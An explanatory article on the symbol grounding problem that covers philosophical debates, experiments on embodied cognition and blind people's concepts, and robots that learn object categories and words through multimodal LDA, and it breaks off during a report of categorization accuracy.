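# How robots and artificial agents link words, images and bodily states into shared concepts

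## What does it mean for a word to be grounded?

Symbol grounding is the connection between a word or other symbol and the thing it is about, made through something other than more words. Most adults have this connection for "lemon". They can pick a lemon out of a fruit bowl, and they know what happens in the mouth when they bite one. A dictionary only links "lemon" to "citrus" and "citrus" to "fruit", which doesn't help a reader who knows none of those words. Symbol grounding began as a problem about minds and computers, but since the 1990s roboticists have also tried to build it into machines that learn words from cameras, microphones and their own movements.

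The standard statement of the problem comes from the psychologist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you have to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one string of unknown characters with another, so you never find out what any of them is about. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but perhaps possible. People who decipher ancient scripts manage something close to it, because they already have a language and know a good deal about the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and a computer program that has only symbols and rules for handling them is in that position. The problem is how the meaning of the symbols could belong to the program itself, when so far it exists only in the heads of the people who read the output.

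Harnad was arguing against the view, held by many cognitive scientists of the time, that thinking is nothing more than manipulating symbols by rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. The philosopher John Searle had attacked this view in 1980 with a thought experiment known as the Chinese room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself doing by hand everything that a Chinese-speaking computer program does. He takes in strings of characters, follows the rules, and hands back strings that a native speaker could have written. Searle argues that because he understands none of the Chinese, a computer following the same rules doesn't either.

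Many critics have noticed a gap in this argument. Even if the man in the room understands nothing, the whole system of man, rule books and perhaps cameras might understand Chinese. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, the philosopher Vincent Müller (2015) accepts this and treats the argument as setting the task of explaining how a system could understand Chinese when the part that shuffles the symbols does not. This is roughly what Harnad went on to attempt.

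### From icons to zebras

Harnad thought that grounding a program's words would take much more than attaching a camera, because most of the difficulty is in picking out the things a word applies to. His proposal starts with sensory input and builds up to words.

Grounding a word starts with telling things apart. To judge whether two animals look the same, and how much they differ if not, a system needs internal copies that preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, such as the outline a horse casts on the retina. Harnad calls these copies iconic representations. The system lays one copy over another and measures the mismatch, which it can do without knowing what a horse is.

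Recognising a horse as a horse takes more than icons. There are too many of them, and they blend into one another, so nothing in them marks the boundary between horses and mules. The system needs a filter to keep only the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse with them. Harnad calls the filter's output a categorical representation. Some filters may be innate, but evolution could hardly have supplied one for every category a person would need, so most must be learned from experience. Harnad suggested that a neural network could do this learning. It receives icons together with feedback about their names and adjusts its connections until it stops confusing one category with another.

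Now the system can attach the name "horse" to the output of the filter. Harnad is careful to say that this is not yet a meaningful symbol, only a label that appears reliably when horses do. Labels become symbols when they combine. If "horse" and "stripes" each have their own filter, then

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

gives the system a new word without any new experience. Someone who had learned to recognise horses and stripes, and had never seen a zebra, could use this formula to identify one at first sight. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from its parts, and Harnad expected the rest of the vocabulary to follow in the same manner.

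This last step would achieve the most, but it has the least support. A striped horse is an easy case because stripes and horses are both visible, and the concept simply combines them. "Holy water" is much harder because it looks exactly like ordinary water. The roboticist Luc Steels (2008) uses it in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* as an example of a word that perception will never ground. A later review, *Solutions and Open Challenges for the Symbol Grounding Problem*, identifies the step from connecting labels with things to connecting symbols with one another as the part that most needs research.

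Harnad offered two tests of success. The symbols must combine and recombine systematically, as the symbols of a formal language do, and the system must be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. He conceded that passing both tests would not guarantee meaning in the subjective sense.

### What two people share when they share a word

Harnad's examples are nearly all visual, but a person's understanding of "lemon" draws on more than sight. Vision, smell, taste, touch and heard words are each a modality, or kind of input, and a system that uses several is multimodal. Picking up and squeezing a lemon produces sensorimotor signals, which come from sensing the world and moving in it. The lemon looks larger as the person reaches for it, and the peel resists the thumb. Eating too many lemons can cause a queasy stomach, which the person feels through interoception,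 the sensing of the body's own state, including heartbeat, hunger and temperature. In a robot, the counterpart is a real or simulated signal of an internal condition, such as battery charge. A concept is a learned category that groups such experiences and makes it possible to predict what has not happened yet, so someone who has the concept of a lemon expects it to taste sour before biting it.

A machine does this grouping through its internal representations, the lists of numbers a model uses to encode its inputs. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space and measure which inputs the model places close together. They can do the same with a language model, a network that learns to predict text and sometimes images and sound too. A model trained only on text is the closest thing anyone has built to Harnad's learner, who must learn a first language from a dictionary. Researchers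 disagree about whether such a model is stuck in the way Harnad said the learner would be. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) says that text-only models recover how concepts relate to one another but not what only perception supplies, while *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that grounding requires only the right patterns of co-occurrence, caused in the right way.

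When we say that two people, or a person and a robot, have the same concept, such as "sour", we can mean quite different things.

Two speakers may call lemons, vinegar and unripe plums sour, and never call honey sour. They then agree on how to use the word, which is enough for one to follow the other's recipe.

They may also organise tastes in the same way. If each of them rated how alike various tastes are, both might put sour close to bitter and far from sweet. This is similarity of structure, and they can lack it while still agreeing in use. For instance, one of them might put sour next to salty but still apply the word "sour" to all the same foods as the other.

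Sourness also may or may not feel the same to both friends. People often mean this sameness of experience when they wonder whether a machine "really" shares their concepts. It is also the hardest kind of sameness to get evidence about, because even if the friends matched on every food and every rating, sourness might still feel different to each of them.

Agreement in how words are used is weak evidence for much else, as a small experiment helps to show. In *Lexical Consensus*, Vera (2026) taught nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "mimsy", to simulated agents that all processed pictures with the same ready-made vision network. The agents learned from different example pictures and still converged on a shared vocabulary. But reaching consensus hardly changed their internal representations, and a comparison with agents that got no feedback from each other indicated that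 most of the stability came from the shared vision network.

The same network also limited what the agents could learn. They easily learned a word for one visual category, but their accuracy was close to chance for a word that covered two categories that look very different. When Vera picked pairs of categories that looked alike but were unrelated in meaning, or the reverse, visual distance explained about a quarter of the otherwise unexplained variation in accuracy, and relatedness of meaning explained almost none. Because Vera had frozen the vision network, the experiment could not test whether talking to others would reshape perception in a system that was free to change. Steels reports that it does so to some extent in his robots, whose colour categories became more similar as they talked, though never identical. He doubts that any two people's networks of meaning are identical either,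 even if they talk every day.

### Who is allowed to help?

Harnad's proposal allows some of the filters to be innate and a teacher to supply the names. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), ruled out most such help. Under their "zero semantical commitment condition", an artificial agent may start with sensors, motors, memory and learning algorithms, but it may not start with any meanings, and nobody may supply them from outside. They reviewed eight proposals from the previous fifteen years and concluded that every one broke the condition.

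They argue, against Harnad, that a category a robot learns still depends on people. A robot with a camera might build icons, filter them, and arrive at the category "four-legged animal". If its network learned from corrected answers, the category came from whoever chose the pictures and made the corrections. If the network sorted the pictures without answers, the designer still had to build in biases about which features to look for, and somebody had to check afterwards whether the resulting groups made sense.

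The first half of this argument is strong, but the second is weaker because a person who inspects the groups afterwards did not help form them. Built-in biases are also a difficult case, since a retina has many and it is not obvious that they amount to meanings.

Taddeo and Floridi's criticism is most persuasive when applied to robots with human teachers. Kismet, a robotic head built at MIT, learned the word "green" from a trainer who held up a green object and said the word. They compare this to uploading a lookup table, since the trainer had already linked the word to the object. They are just as critical of guessing games between robots. They argue that such games show how agents come to share words that are already grounded, and that adding more people to the Chinese dictionary problem does not solve it.

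They then proposed their own design in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007), a robot made of two coupled machines. One moves around the laboratory, and each kind of action, such as turning left, puts it into a distinct internal state. The other takes those states as data and attaches symbols to them. At first, a symbol's meaning is just the internal state that goes with an action. The robot's goals play no part in that meaning, so, they argue, the designer's purposes cannot influence it.

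Müller objects that leaving out purposes leaves out too much. If nothing the robot does counts as better or worse, it cannot use a symbol wrongly, and it is hard to see why a label that can never be wrong should count as a word. The robot would be like a sunflower turning to the light, a comparison Taddeo and Floridi themselves draw. If something does count as success, the standard came from somewhere, and Taddeo and Floridi had faulted Kismet for that. Müller concludes that nobody can meet the condition, including Taddeo and Floridi, who set it.

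This seems right about the 2007 robot, but it may not be enough to dismiss the condition altogether. Müller himself observes that plants have goals but no meanings, so a designer could perhaps build in a goal without a meaning. But Taddeo and Floridi would have to allow built-in goals, and their judgments of other people's robots suggest they do not.

Steels uses a different criterion and says that robots have met it. He considers a symbol grounded when there is a working method, such as a pattern recogniser, for deciding whether its concept fits a given object. By that definition alone, Shakey solved the problem in the early 1970s, because the robot could obey an instruction to go into the next room and approach the big pyramid. Steels does not count Shakey, because its programmers had worked out every link between word and world by hand. He also does not count robots that learn from human-chosen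 examples, so up to this point he agrees with Taddeo and Floridi.

He requires a group of agents with bodies that find their own distinctions because they matter for some task, develop their own ways of detecting them, and invent and agree on their own words. He reports that his agents did all of this in a game where they named colour samples to one another, using words they had invented, such as "wabado". Populations of 20 agents started with no words and reached almost total success in the game.

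Müller objects that the experimenter decided what counted as "success". Steels wrote the script of the game, including the turn-taking, the pointing, and the rule that strengthens a word after it works. This does not undo the result, since the agents did invent the words and draw the boundaries between colours. But Steels also says that something is meaningful when it matters for survival, work, social life and so on, and his example is the colour that marks a poisonous mushroom. Colour had no comparable importance for his robots, so "solved" is too strong. Steels had a working mechanism for how words for perceptible things can arise in a group of agents that someone has already set up to play the game.

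### Would an infant pass?

Whatever grounding is, children end up with it, so a criterion that they fail needs a second look.

Human infants fail Taddeo and Floridi's condition if it is read literally. An infant is born with a predisposition to acquire language and grows up among fluent adults who pass on an existing one. Taddeo and Floridi themselves say that we may assume these facts about humans but not about machines. The predisposition might be allowed if it doesn't count as a meaning, but the adults are plainly outside help. Taddeo and Floridi can reasonably reply that they want to know how meaning could begin where there was none, and a child among speakers is not an instance of that. But then the condition is about origins. A robot that breaks it may still have words that are connected to the world, though its history doesn't explain where such connections first came from.

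Steels faces a milder version of the same difficulty. He writes that learning an existing human language from examples, as a child does, will never solve the problem by itself. By that standard, a child who only absorbed English from her parents would seem to fail. But his own evidence suggests that children can meet his requirement. He discusses a drawing of a double-decker bus by a four-year-old called Monica, who filled the page with windows and wheels and put the conductor, with his ticket machine, in the middle. The drawing doesn't look much like a bus, but it shows what mattered to Monica about buses. His requirement therefore makes more sense if it concerns whether an agent can come up with its own meanings when it needs them. Monica showed this ability in her drawing, but a robot that has only learned from labelled examples has not yet shown it.

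Harnad's tests give the most natural answer. A newborn fails them, while a toddler passes for a few words at first and later for more. A child can still pass if it relies on innate equipment and parental correction.

Floridi has since reframed the argument in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025), which distinguishes three kinds of grounding: through sensing and moving, through reliable causal channels from the world, and through taking part in a community whose members give reasons and answer for what they say. A one-year-old who says "milk" and reaches for the bottle seems to have the first two kinds, but not the third, which takes years to develop.

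They also hold that present-day robots fall well short, because a robot processes representations of sensor data and lacks people's experiential access to the world. This is harder to accept, since an optic nerve also carries signals and nobody thinks it cuts the infant off from the milk. The argument must therefore depend on the word "experiential", which makes it an objection about whether the robot feels anything rather than about how its words connect to things.

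Müller distinguishes an easy problem of meaning from a hard one. The easy problem is to explain and reproduce what meaning enables a system to do. The hard problem is to explain how physical processes give rise to meaning at all, which he thinks directly involves conscious experience. Building robots that learn words is an attempt at the easy problem, and in his view it does not address the hard one.

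## Do people's words depend on their senses and movements?

In Harnad's scheme, the name "horse" is separate from the sensory filter that picks out horses. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou (1999), in *Perceptual symbol systems*, asked why a mind would need the separate symbol. If memories of seeing and hearing dogs connect a symbol for dogs to the animals, a person could think about dogs using those memories alone.

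On Barsalou's theory, when a child strokes a purring cat, attention picks out part of the experience, such as the purr, and the brain stores a record of how its hearing areas responded. Later, the brain can partly recreate that response without a cat present. As the child meets more cats, the records build up into what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can produce endless variations on a purr. People also have simulators for actions, such as lifting and running, and for inner states, such as being hungry or comparing two things. Understanding the word "purr" means, at least in part, running its simulator. This need not be conscious, so the theory isn't disproved if someone reads the word without hearing a purr in their mind.

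The rival theory is that concepts are amodal, meaning they belong to no particular sense. In this theory, the brain translates what it perceives into a separate code that looks nothing like the original. A chair might become a list (seat, back, legs), and the symbols for blue and green need not be any more alike than those for blue and red. Barsalou grants that such codes are good at combining ideas, stating facts and handling abstractions. But he objects that nobody has explained how the translation works or found it in the brain, and that amodal theories can explain any result after the fact.

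The last complaint matters for the experiments because amodal theorists can explain sensory activity during reading as a by-product of understanding. The psychologists Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza are the best-known defenders of this possibility. Someone who reads "lemon" may start to salivate, but nobody thinks the saliva is part of what "lemon" means. Similarly, the reader could get the meaning first, and activity could then spread to the taste or motor areas. Finding the activity therefore doesn't show which view is right. Interfering with it should also interfere with understanding if Barsalou is right, but not if the activity is a by-product.

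### Reading "kick"

In 2004, Olaf Hauk, Ingrid Johnsrude and Friedemann Pulvermüller scanned the brains of people silently reading words for actions of the face, arm and leg, such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". The same people also moved their tongues, fingers and feet in the scanner. The three kinds of words activated different places along the strip of cortex that controls movement, each overlapping or next to the place activated by the matching movement.

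This result is consistent with the by-product view. This type of scan measures blood flow, which lags seconds behind brain activity, while reading a word takes a fraction of a second. The scan therefore can't show whether the leg area helped the reader understand "kick" or became active only afterwards.

Magnetic stimulation gives more direct evidence of cause, because a pulse through the skull briefly changes the activity of the brain area beneath it. *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms* (Lynott, Connell and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which stimulating the hand area helped people to recognise "pick" as a word, relative to "kick", and stimulating the leg area did the reverse. It also cites evidence that people with Parkinson's disease, which damages the motor system, have particular trouble with verbs for hand actions.

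The stimulation result is better evidence than any scan, but it supports only a fairly modest claim. The pulses changed how easily participants decided whether a string of letters was a word, a task that takes little thought about what the word means. They didn't stop anyone from knowing what kicking is. The Parkinson's result is harder to explain away, but the disease can affect thinking as well as movement, so it doesn't isolate the role of movement.

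### Handing Art a pen

The best-known behavioural evidence comes from a 2002 study in which Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from their body. "Art handed you the pen" describes a movement towards the reader, and "You handed Art the pen" describes a movement away. People answered faster when their hand moved in the same direction as the pen, a result called the action-sentence compatibility effect. The difference was 155 milliseconds in an experiment with 35 people, who took about 1.8 seconds to answer on average, and 170 milliseconds in another experiment. If understanding a sentence means re-running the movement it describes, the hand would already be prepared to move in that direction.

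Nearly two decades later, *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reported a test of a version of the task in 18 laboratories. The team, which also included Glenberg, registered its methods in advance and specified that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be negligible and one over 100 would fit the earlier findings. Participants held down a button while they listened to 80 sentences, half of them scrambled ("Art the pen handed you"). If a sentence made sense, they let go and pressed a key nearer to the body or farther from it, depending on the colour of a square on the screen. The team measured how soon they let go.

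The team analysed 1,278 people from 18 laboratories and did not find the effect. No single laboratory found a reliable effect on its own either. In the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers, people who heard a sentence about receiving let go after 1,928 milliseconds when they had to move towards themselves and 1,929 when they had to move away. For sentences about giving, the two figures were 1,941 and 1,942.

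Morey and colleagues are cautious in their conclusion because they tested only one version of one task, a 2006 variant that differs somewhat from the original, and their result leaves the evidence from brain imaging and other behavioural experiments intact. But they also mention that Megan Papesh had already run two close replications of the original experiment and found no effect. *On the nature of action-sentence compatibility effects* (2024) describes such effects as the primary support for strong versions of the theory, and notes that attempts to repeat and extend them have failed.

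Even a solid effect would not have decided between the theories, since by-product activity in the motor system could also help the hand start sooner. The lack of an effect weakens Barsalou's case more, because his side had used the effect as evidence. Defenders can reply that a re-run is only ever partial and may be too faint to affect the hand, and they may well be right. But if the theory fits both a 9% effect and no effect, it has the same fault that Barsalou found in its rival.

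### What people born blind know about colour and animals

A person blind from birth cannot re-run a memory of seeing a crow or the colour yellow. The philosopher John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make such a person understand colour. A blind man might learn to say that marigolds are yellow while thinking that "yellow" named their texture.

Blind adults know much more about color than Locke expected, including that red is closer to orange than to green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (2018) that people blind from early in life even share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

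The most detailed comparison is Kim, Elli and Bedny's *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019). In it, 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, and then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs identically, and 0 would mean no relation. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people put the pig with the flamingo, and the polar bear with the sheep and the swan, but blind people's piles showed no such groups.

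Blind and sighted people also broadly agreed in other tasks, but blind people's answers were less detailed. When participants ordered animals by size, the average order was nearly the same in both groups, but blind people drew fewer distinctions. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025), both groups knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

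Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can infer that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird. This does not work for colour, because related animals often differ in it. The researchers argue against the idea that blind people learn about appearance from sighted people's descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of the three features to put into words and shape the hardest. If blind people had learned from descriptions, they should have known colour best.

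I would not rule out description so quickly, one might say, since being easy to describe is different from being often described.

People rarely mention that an elephant is grey. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) made a similar point in their reply to Kim and colleagues, *Sighted people’s language is not helpful for blind individuals’ acquisition of typical animal colors*. If sighted people's talk carries little information about animal colours, then people who learn from it would know those colours poorly.

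Later experiments support inference better because they used objects that nobody could have described to the participants. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a study in which Kim's group invented an island with unfamiliar objects, such as green gems that the islanders use for power. Participants guessed whether the next gem would be the same colour. Blind and sighted people alike expected natural objects to share a colour, as well as manufactured objects whose colour serves a purpose, but not other manufactured objects. Yet when the researchers asked for a common colour of bananas, only half of the blind participants said yellow, while nearly all the sighted ones did.

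In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual. The average blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for the average sighted participant. Their reasons differed more than their answers. One sighted participant said the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while one blind participant said colours grab a child's attention.

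These results separate two of the senses in which people can share a concept: using a word in the same way and organising things in the same way. *Haptic Compensation* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants correctly named the colours of fruit and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. They agreed with sighted people in their use of "yellow", but colour played a much smaller part in how they organised the foods.

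Blind people also draw on their other senses. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences in Blind and Sighted Individuals* (2025), participants conveyed words using silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big or remote to handle, but just as often for things people pick up, such as a banana, which both groups might mime peeling.

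Brain imaging of blind people complicates one of Barsalou's arguments. He pointed out that damage to the visual system disrupts knowledge of things people know mainly by sight, such as birds, and concluded that this knowledge is partly visual. But *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports distinctive responses to living things in the brains of people born blind, so a brain area can specialise in animals without storing any visual experience of them. This result may not fully apply to sighted people, because blindness changes the brain. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* (2021), areas that serve vision in sighted people respond to language in people born blind, who may even understand complicated sentences better than sighted people do.

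### Rating forty thousand words

Most of these experiments use a few dozen words. To study the role of the senses and the body across a whole adult vocabulary, Lynott and colleagues collected ratings for 39,707 English words from 3,500 native speakers recruited online. Raters saw one word at a time and judged how much they experienced it through each of six senses, or by acting with each of five parts of the body, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (greatly). On average, about 18 people rated each word for the senses and 19 for actions.

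| Scale | Mean rating | A word that scores highest on it |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 2.90 | cloud |
| Hearing | 1.51 | thunder |
| Touch | 1.07 | prickly |
| Interoception | 1.03 | ulcer |
| Smell | 0.39 | perfume |
| Taste | 0.32 | pizza |
| Head, apart from the mouth | 2.28 | stare |
| Hand and arm | 1.45 | throw |
| Mouth and throat | 1.26 | eat |
| Torso | 0.82 | slouch |
| Foot and leg | 0.81 | kick |

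The examples are the researchers' own, and each scores highest among the senses or among the body parts. For 57% of the words, vision was rated higher than all ten other scales. Lynott and colleagues infer that most English word meanings are grounded in visual experience, but the ratings can't show that. Raters could report how they come across clouds but not what their brains do when they read "cloud", and a blind person can use the word correctly.

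When reading, people are quicker to recognise words rated as more strongly linked to the senses and to action. These ratings are also more informative than a single score for how concrete a word is, which tends to favour vision and neglect smell. However, raters saw each word alone, so a score for "bat" mixes up the animal and the club. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* deals with this by collecting ratings for ambiguous words in context.

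### Republics and debts

Words like "account" get low ratings on all six senses, and it is hard to say which experiences people would re-run to understand them. Barsalou argues that people simulate whole situations, including their own thoughts and feelings. For "debt", this might mean simulating taking the money and later having a nagging sense that they must pay it back.

People who understand debt seem to share knowledge of what follows from it: the borrower must repay it, and the lender can forgive it. Two people with very different memories of owing money can still agree on who owes what to whom. A replay of past sensations doesn't obviously contain this knowledge. It seems to explain how people understand a loan between friends, but no one in particular feels a government's debt.

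Many researchers sympathetic to Barsalou therefore look for additional sources of meaning. One is language. The philosopher Guy Dove argues that people store some knowledge in the associations and inferences that connect words, alongside what they store from the senses, and that this helps them to abstract and generalise. Another source is other people. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* repeats the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech but still uses "elm" correctly, because the community has experts who can tell them apart. Feeling may be a third source, since raters link words such as "serenity" and "fear" to sensations inside the body.

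Feeling contributes little to the concept of "republic", so people have to learn it mostly through language and from others. They can learn a good deal this way, as colour shows. *Consensus Paper* (2023), a review of research on abstract concepts, observes that colour is an abstract idea for someone born blind, who has to learn about it from other people. Such a person can still use the idea to reason about gems on an imaginary island.

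Concepts can rely on language without leading back to Harnad's dictionary, as long as some of the words have another kind of support. "Republic" can get its meaning from "vote" and "ruler", much as "zebra" did from "horse" and "stripes". A harder problem is that people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do algebra and reason about other people's minds. Language may have helped them acquire these abilities, but they evidently don't need it every time they use them.

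### How much of the claim survives?

Embodied cognition is a research programme that gives the body a central part in thinking, though its claims vary greatly in strength. Dove's (2021) Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Embodied Cognition*, which he revised in November 2026, describes a once fringe movement that has become respectable without settling its main disputes. Critics still argue that it treats the body as part of thinking when the body is only one of its causes. The entry on grounded cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the pushback to papers from 2007 to 2009, including Mahon and Caramazza's.

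The strongest claim, that understanding a word always consists of re-running the experiences it describes, is very probably false. Blind people reason well about colours they have never seen, and the experimental result that seemed to show sentences affecting hand movements did not hold up.

The evidence does support a weaker claim, that what people have sensed and done supplies part of the content of their concepts, especially the fine detail. Blind people can know roughly what animals look like without knowing that flamingos and pigs are the same colour. The stimulation experiments also show that the motor system can affect how easily people recognise some words.

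But an amodal theorist can also accept this weaker claim. If the brain translates everything it perceives into a separate code, a person who never saw a flamingo will still have less to translate. So the studies of blind people show that concepts depend on the senses for some of their content, but not whether the brain stores that content in a sensory form. They also don't show that people could learn these concepts from language alone, because everyone studied had grown up touching, hearing and moving about in the world that the words describe.

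## How does a machine link a word to what it sees, hears and touches?

A parent holds up a ball in front of a robot and says "look at the nice ball". People don't pause between words, so the robot hears an unbroken stream of sound and has to work out where "ball" begins and ends. It also has to connect "ball" with the round object rather than with the hand, the carpet or the colour red.

The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine famously described the problem of working out what a word refers to. In his example, someone points towards a rabbit in a field and says "gavagai", which could mean the rabbit, the field or the rabbit's colour. *Pragmatically Framed Cross-Situational Noun Learning Using Computational Reinforcement Models* lists other difficulties for infants: people talk about things that aren't there, many words don't name objects, and speakers don't always touch or point to what they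 mean.

### Finding the word and finding the thing

*Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues, 2015), a survey of robots that learn language, describes several clues that help infants find where words begin and end. Some sounds regularly follow one another within a word but not from one word to the next, and eight-month-old infants can pick out words from these regularities alone. Stress and pauses also help, as does what the child is looking at. If a child hears two different sentences while looking at an apple, the sounds they share may well be the word "apple".

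Deb Roy and Alex Pentland relied on this last clue in CELL (cross-channel early lexical learning), a program they described in 2002. They gave it untranscribed recordings of people talking to infants, together with views of objects. According to Heinrich, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Crossmodal Language Grounding in an Embodied Neurocognitive Model*, CELL turned speech and the shapes of objects into fixed-length lists of numbers and built its vocabulary from associations between the two. Roy and Pentland could address both problems with the same evidence, because a stretch of sound that keeps recurring with the same shape is probably a word, and probably the name of that shape. In their survey, Taniguchi and colleagues describe the results as imperfect but encouraging.

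Quine's problem was easier for CELL than it is for a child. Rasheed and Amin (2016) point out in *Developmental and Evolutionary Lexicon Acquisition in Cognitive Agents/Robots with Grounding Principle* that CELL allowed only one object in each scene and could not detect what the speaker was attending to. Chen Yu and colleagues later used scenes with several objects, and selected part of the scene based on the direction of the speaker's gaze.

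A learner with no gaze to follow can wait for more examples. If it hears "ball" once when a ball and a shoe are in view, and again when a ball and a cup are in view, only the ball fits both occasions. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning. *Combining Unsupervised and Supervised Learning for Sample Efficient Continuous Language Grounding* explains it as finding the intersection of the sets of candidate meanings. Adults and children can learn words this way in the laboratory.

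It is less clear how well this works at home, where a parent may say "ball" while the ball is under the sofa. A learner that ruled out every absent object would then rule out the right one. For a long time researchers couldn't settle the question with computer models, because they gave the models tidy lists, such as the words "look", "a" and "ball" with the labels BALL and SHOE, instead of scenes. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) recounts critics' objection that such lists hid the clutter that makes the problem hard. The two mechanisms below start from sensor data instead, and they weigh evidence over many occasions, so a few misleading ones do little harm.

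### A hidden category behind sight, sound and touch

Tomoaki Nakamura, Takayuki Nagai, Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues have used a statistical method called multimodal latent Dirichlet allocation (multimodal LDA) to let robots form categories of objects. It adapts a method for sorting documents by topic. If "goal" and "referee" often appear in the same newspaper articles, a program can infer a hidden topic that accounts for both, without any prior information about football. Nakamura and colleagues replaced the articles with objects and added sights, sounds and pressures to the words, so that the hidden topic becomes a hidden category of object.

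*Online Object Categorization Using Multimodal Information Autonomously Acquired by a Mobile Robot*, by Araki, Nakamura and colleagues, describes a robot of this sort. When the robot finds an unfamiliar object on a table, it places the object on a small turntable held in one hand and collects 36 images from different angles. It grasps the object five times with fingers that carry 162 pressure sensors. Then it shakes the object and records the sound with a microphone in its hand. A person may also describe the object, but the robot can do without a description.

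The robot next reduces all this to counts. For vision, the designers prepared 500 standard types of image patch in advance, and the program counts how many patches of the object are closest to each type. It does the same with 50 types of sound and 15 types of pressure reading. It also counts words, using a list of 145 that people used in the experiments. Each object ends up as four lists of counts, which do not record where on the object a patch was or the order of the words.

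The model then assumes that a simple random process generated the counts. Every object has its own mixture of hidden categories, such as 90% category A and 10% category B. The process produces each feature of the object by picking a category at random according to the mixture, then picking a feature at random from that category. Each category has a separate list of probabilities for each modality. Category A might make smooth patches likely in vision, a sloshing noise likely in sound, and "bottle" likely among the words. The assumption is unrealistic but useful, because the program can work backwards from an object's features to the categories that would have made them likely.

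To do this the program uses a procedure called Gibbs sampling. It begins by assigning every feature of every object to a category at random. Then it goes through the features one at a time. It sets aside the current assignment of a feature and calculates how well each category would suit it, given how all the other features are assigned at that moment. The probability of category $k$ is proportional to

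$$(N_{kd}+\alpha)\times\frac{N_{mko}+\beta}{N_{mk}+D_m\beta}$$

Here $N_{kd}$ is the number of other features of this object, in any modality, that currently belong to category $k$. $N_{mko}$ is the number of times this feature belongs to category $k$ across all objects, and $N_{mk}$ is the number of features of any type in that modality that belong to category $k$. $D_m$ is the number of possible features in the modality. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ smooth the counts, so that a category with a count of zero still has a nonzero probability.

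Suppose the feature is a sloshing noise from a bottle, there are ten possible types of sound, and both constants are 1. Five other features of the bottle currently belong to category A and two to category B. The sloshing noise accounts for 8 of the 20 sounds in A, but only 1 of the 20 sounds in B. The two scores are

$$\text{A: }(5+1)\times\frac{8+1}{20+10}=1.8\qquad\text{B: }(2+1)\times\frac{1+1}{20+10}=0.2$$

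Category A therefore has a probability of 1.8 / 2.0, or 0.9. The program draws a category at random with these odds rather than always choosing the likelier one, so one time in ten it assigns the noise to B. This keeps it from settling too early on a poor arrangement. The program then moves on to the next feature and repeats the process until the counts stop changing much.

The left-hand part of each score makes features of the same object more likely to end up in the same category, whichever sense they came through. If sloshing had been equally common in A and B, the bottle's other features would still have made A twice as likely as B. The fraction makes the same feature more likely to end up in the same category across different objects. The machine sorts words by the same procedure. "Bottle" ends up in category A because people say it about objects that look, feel and sound like the other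 members of A, and the link between the word and the thing consists only of this.

Once the robot has its categories, it can predict what it has not yet sensed. Suppose it sees a new object that it can't reach. It keeps the categories' lists of probabilities fixed and runs the sampling only on the new visual features, which gives a mixture of, say, 0.9 of A and 0.1 of B. If "bottle" makes up 40% of the words in A and 5% of the words in B, the robot expects "bottle" with a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.37. It can predict the sound of shaking the object or the pressure of gripping it in the same way. It can also predict an object's appearance from a word. *Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence* (2021), which extends the method to agents exchanging signs, treats this as a model of recalling an image on hearing a word. The hidden categories count as concepts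 because they allow such predictions.

### Does the robot sort things as people do?

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Word Discovery based on Double Articulation Analysis with Co-occurrence Cues*, Taniguchi, Murakami and colleagues (2022) tested the method using sensor data on 24 objects. People would sort these into seven categories: stuffed toys, sweets, bottles, balls, spray cans, food cans and cup noodles. A Japanese speaker recorded 75 short sentences about the objects, such as "this is a toy" and "the spray can is hard". The researchers measured how often the program's categories matched the human ones.

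Accuracy was 56% with sight, sound and touch but no words. It rose to 87.5% when the researchers added a correct transcript of the sentences.

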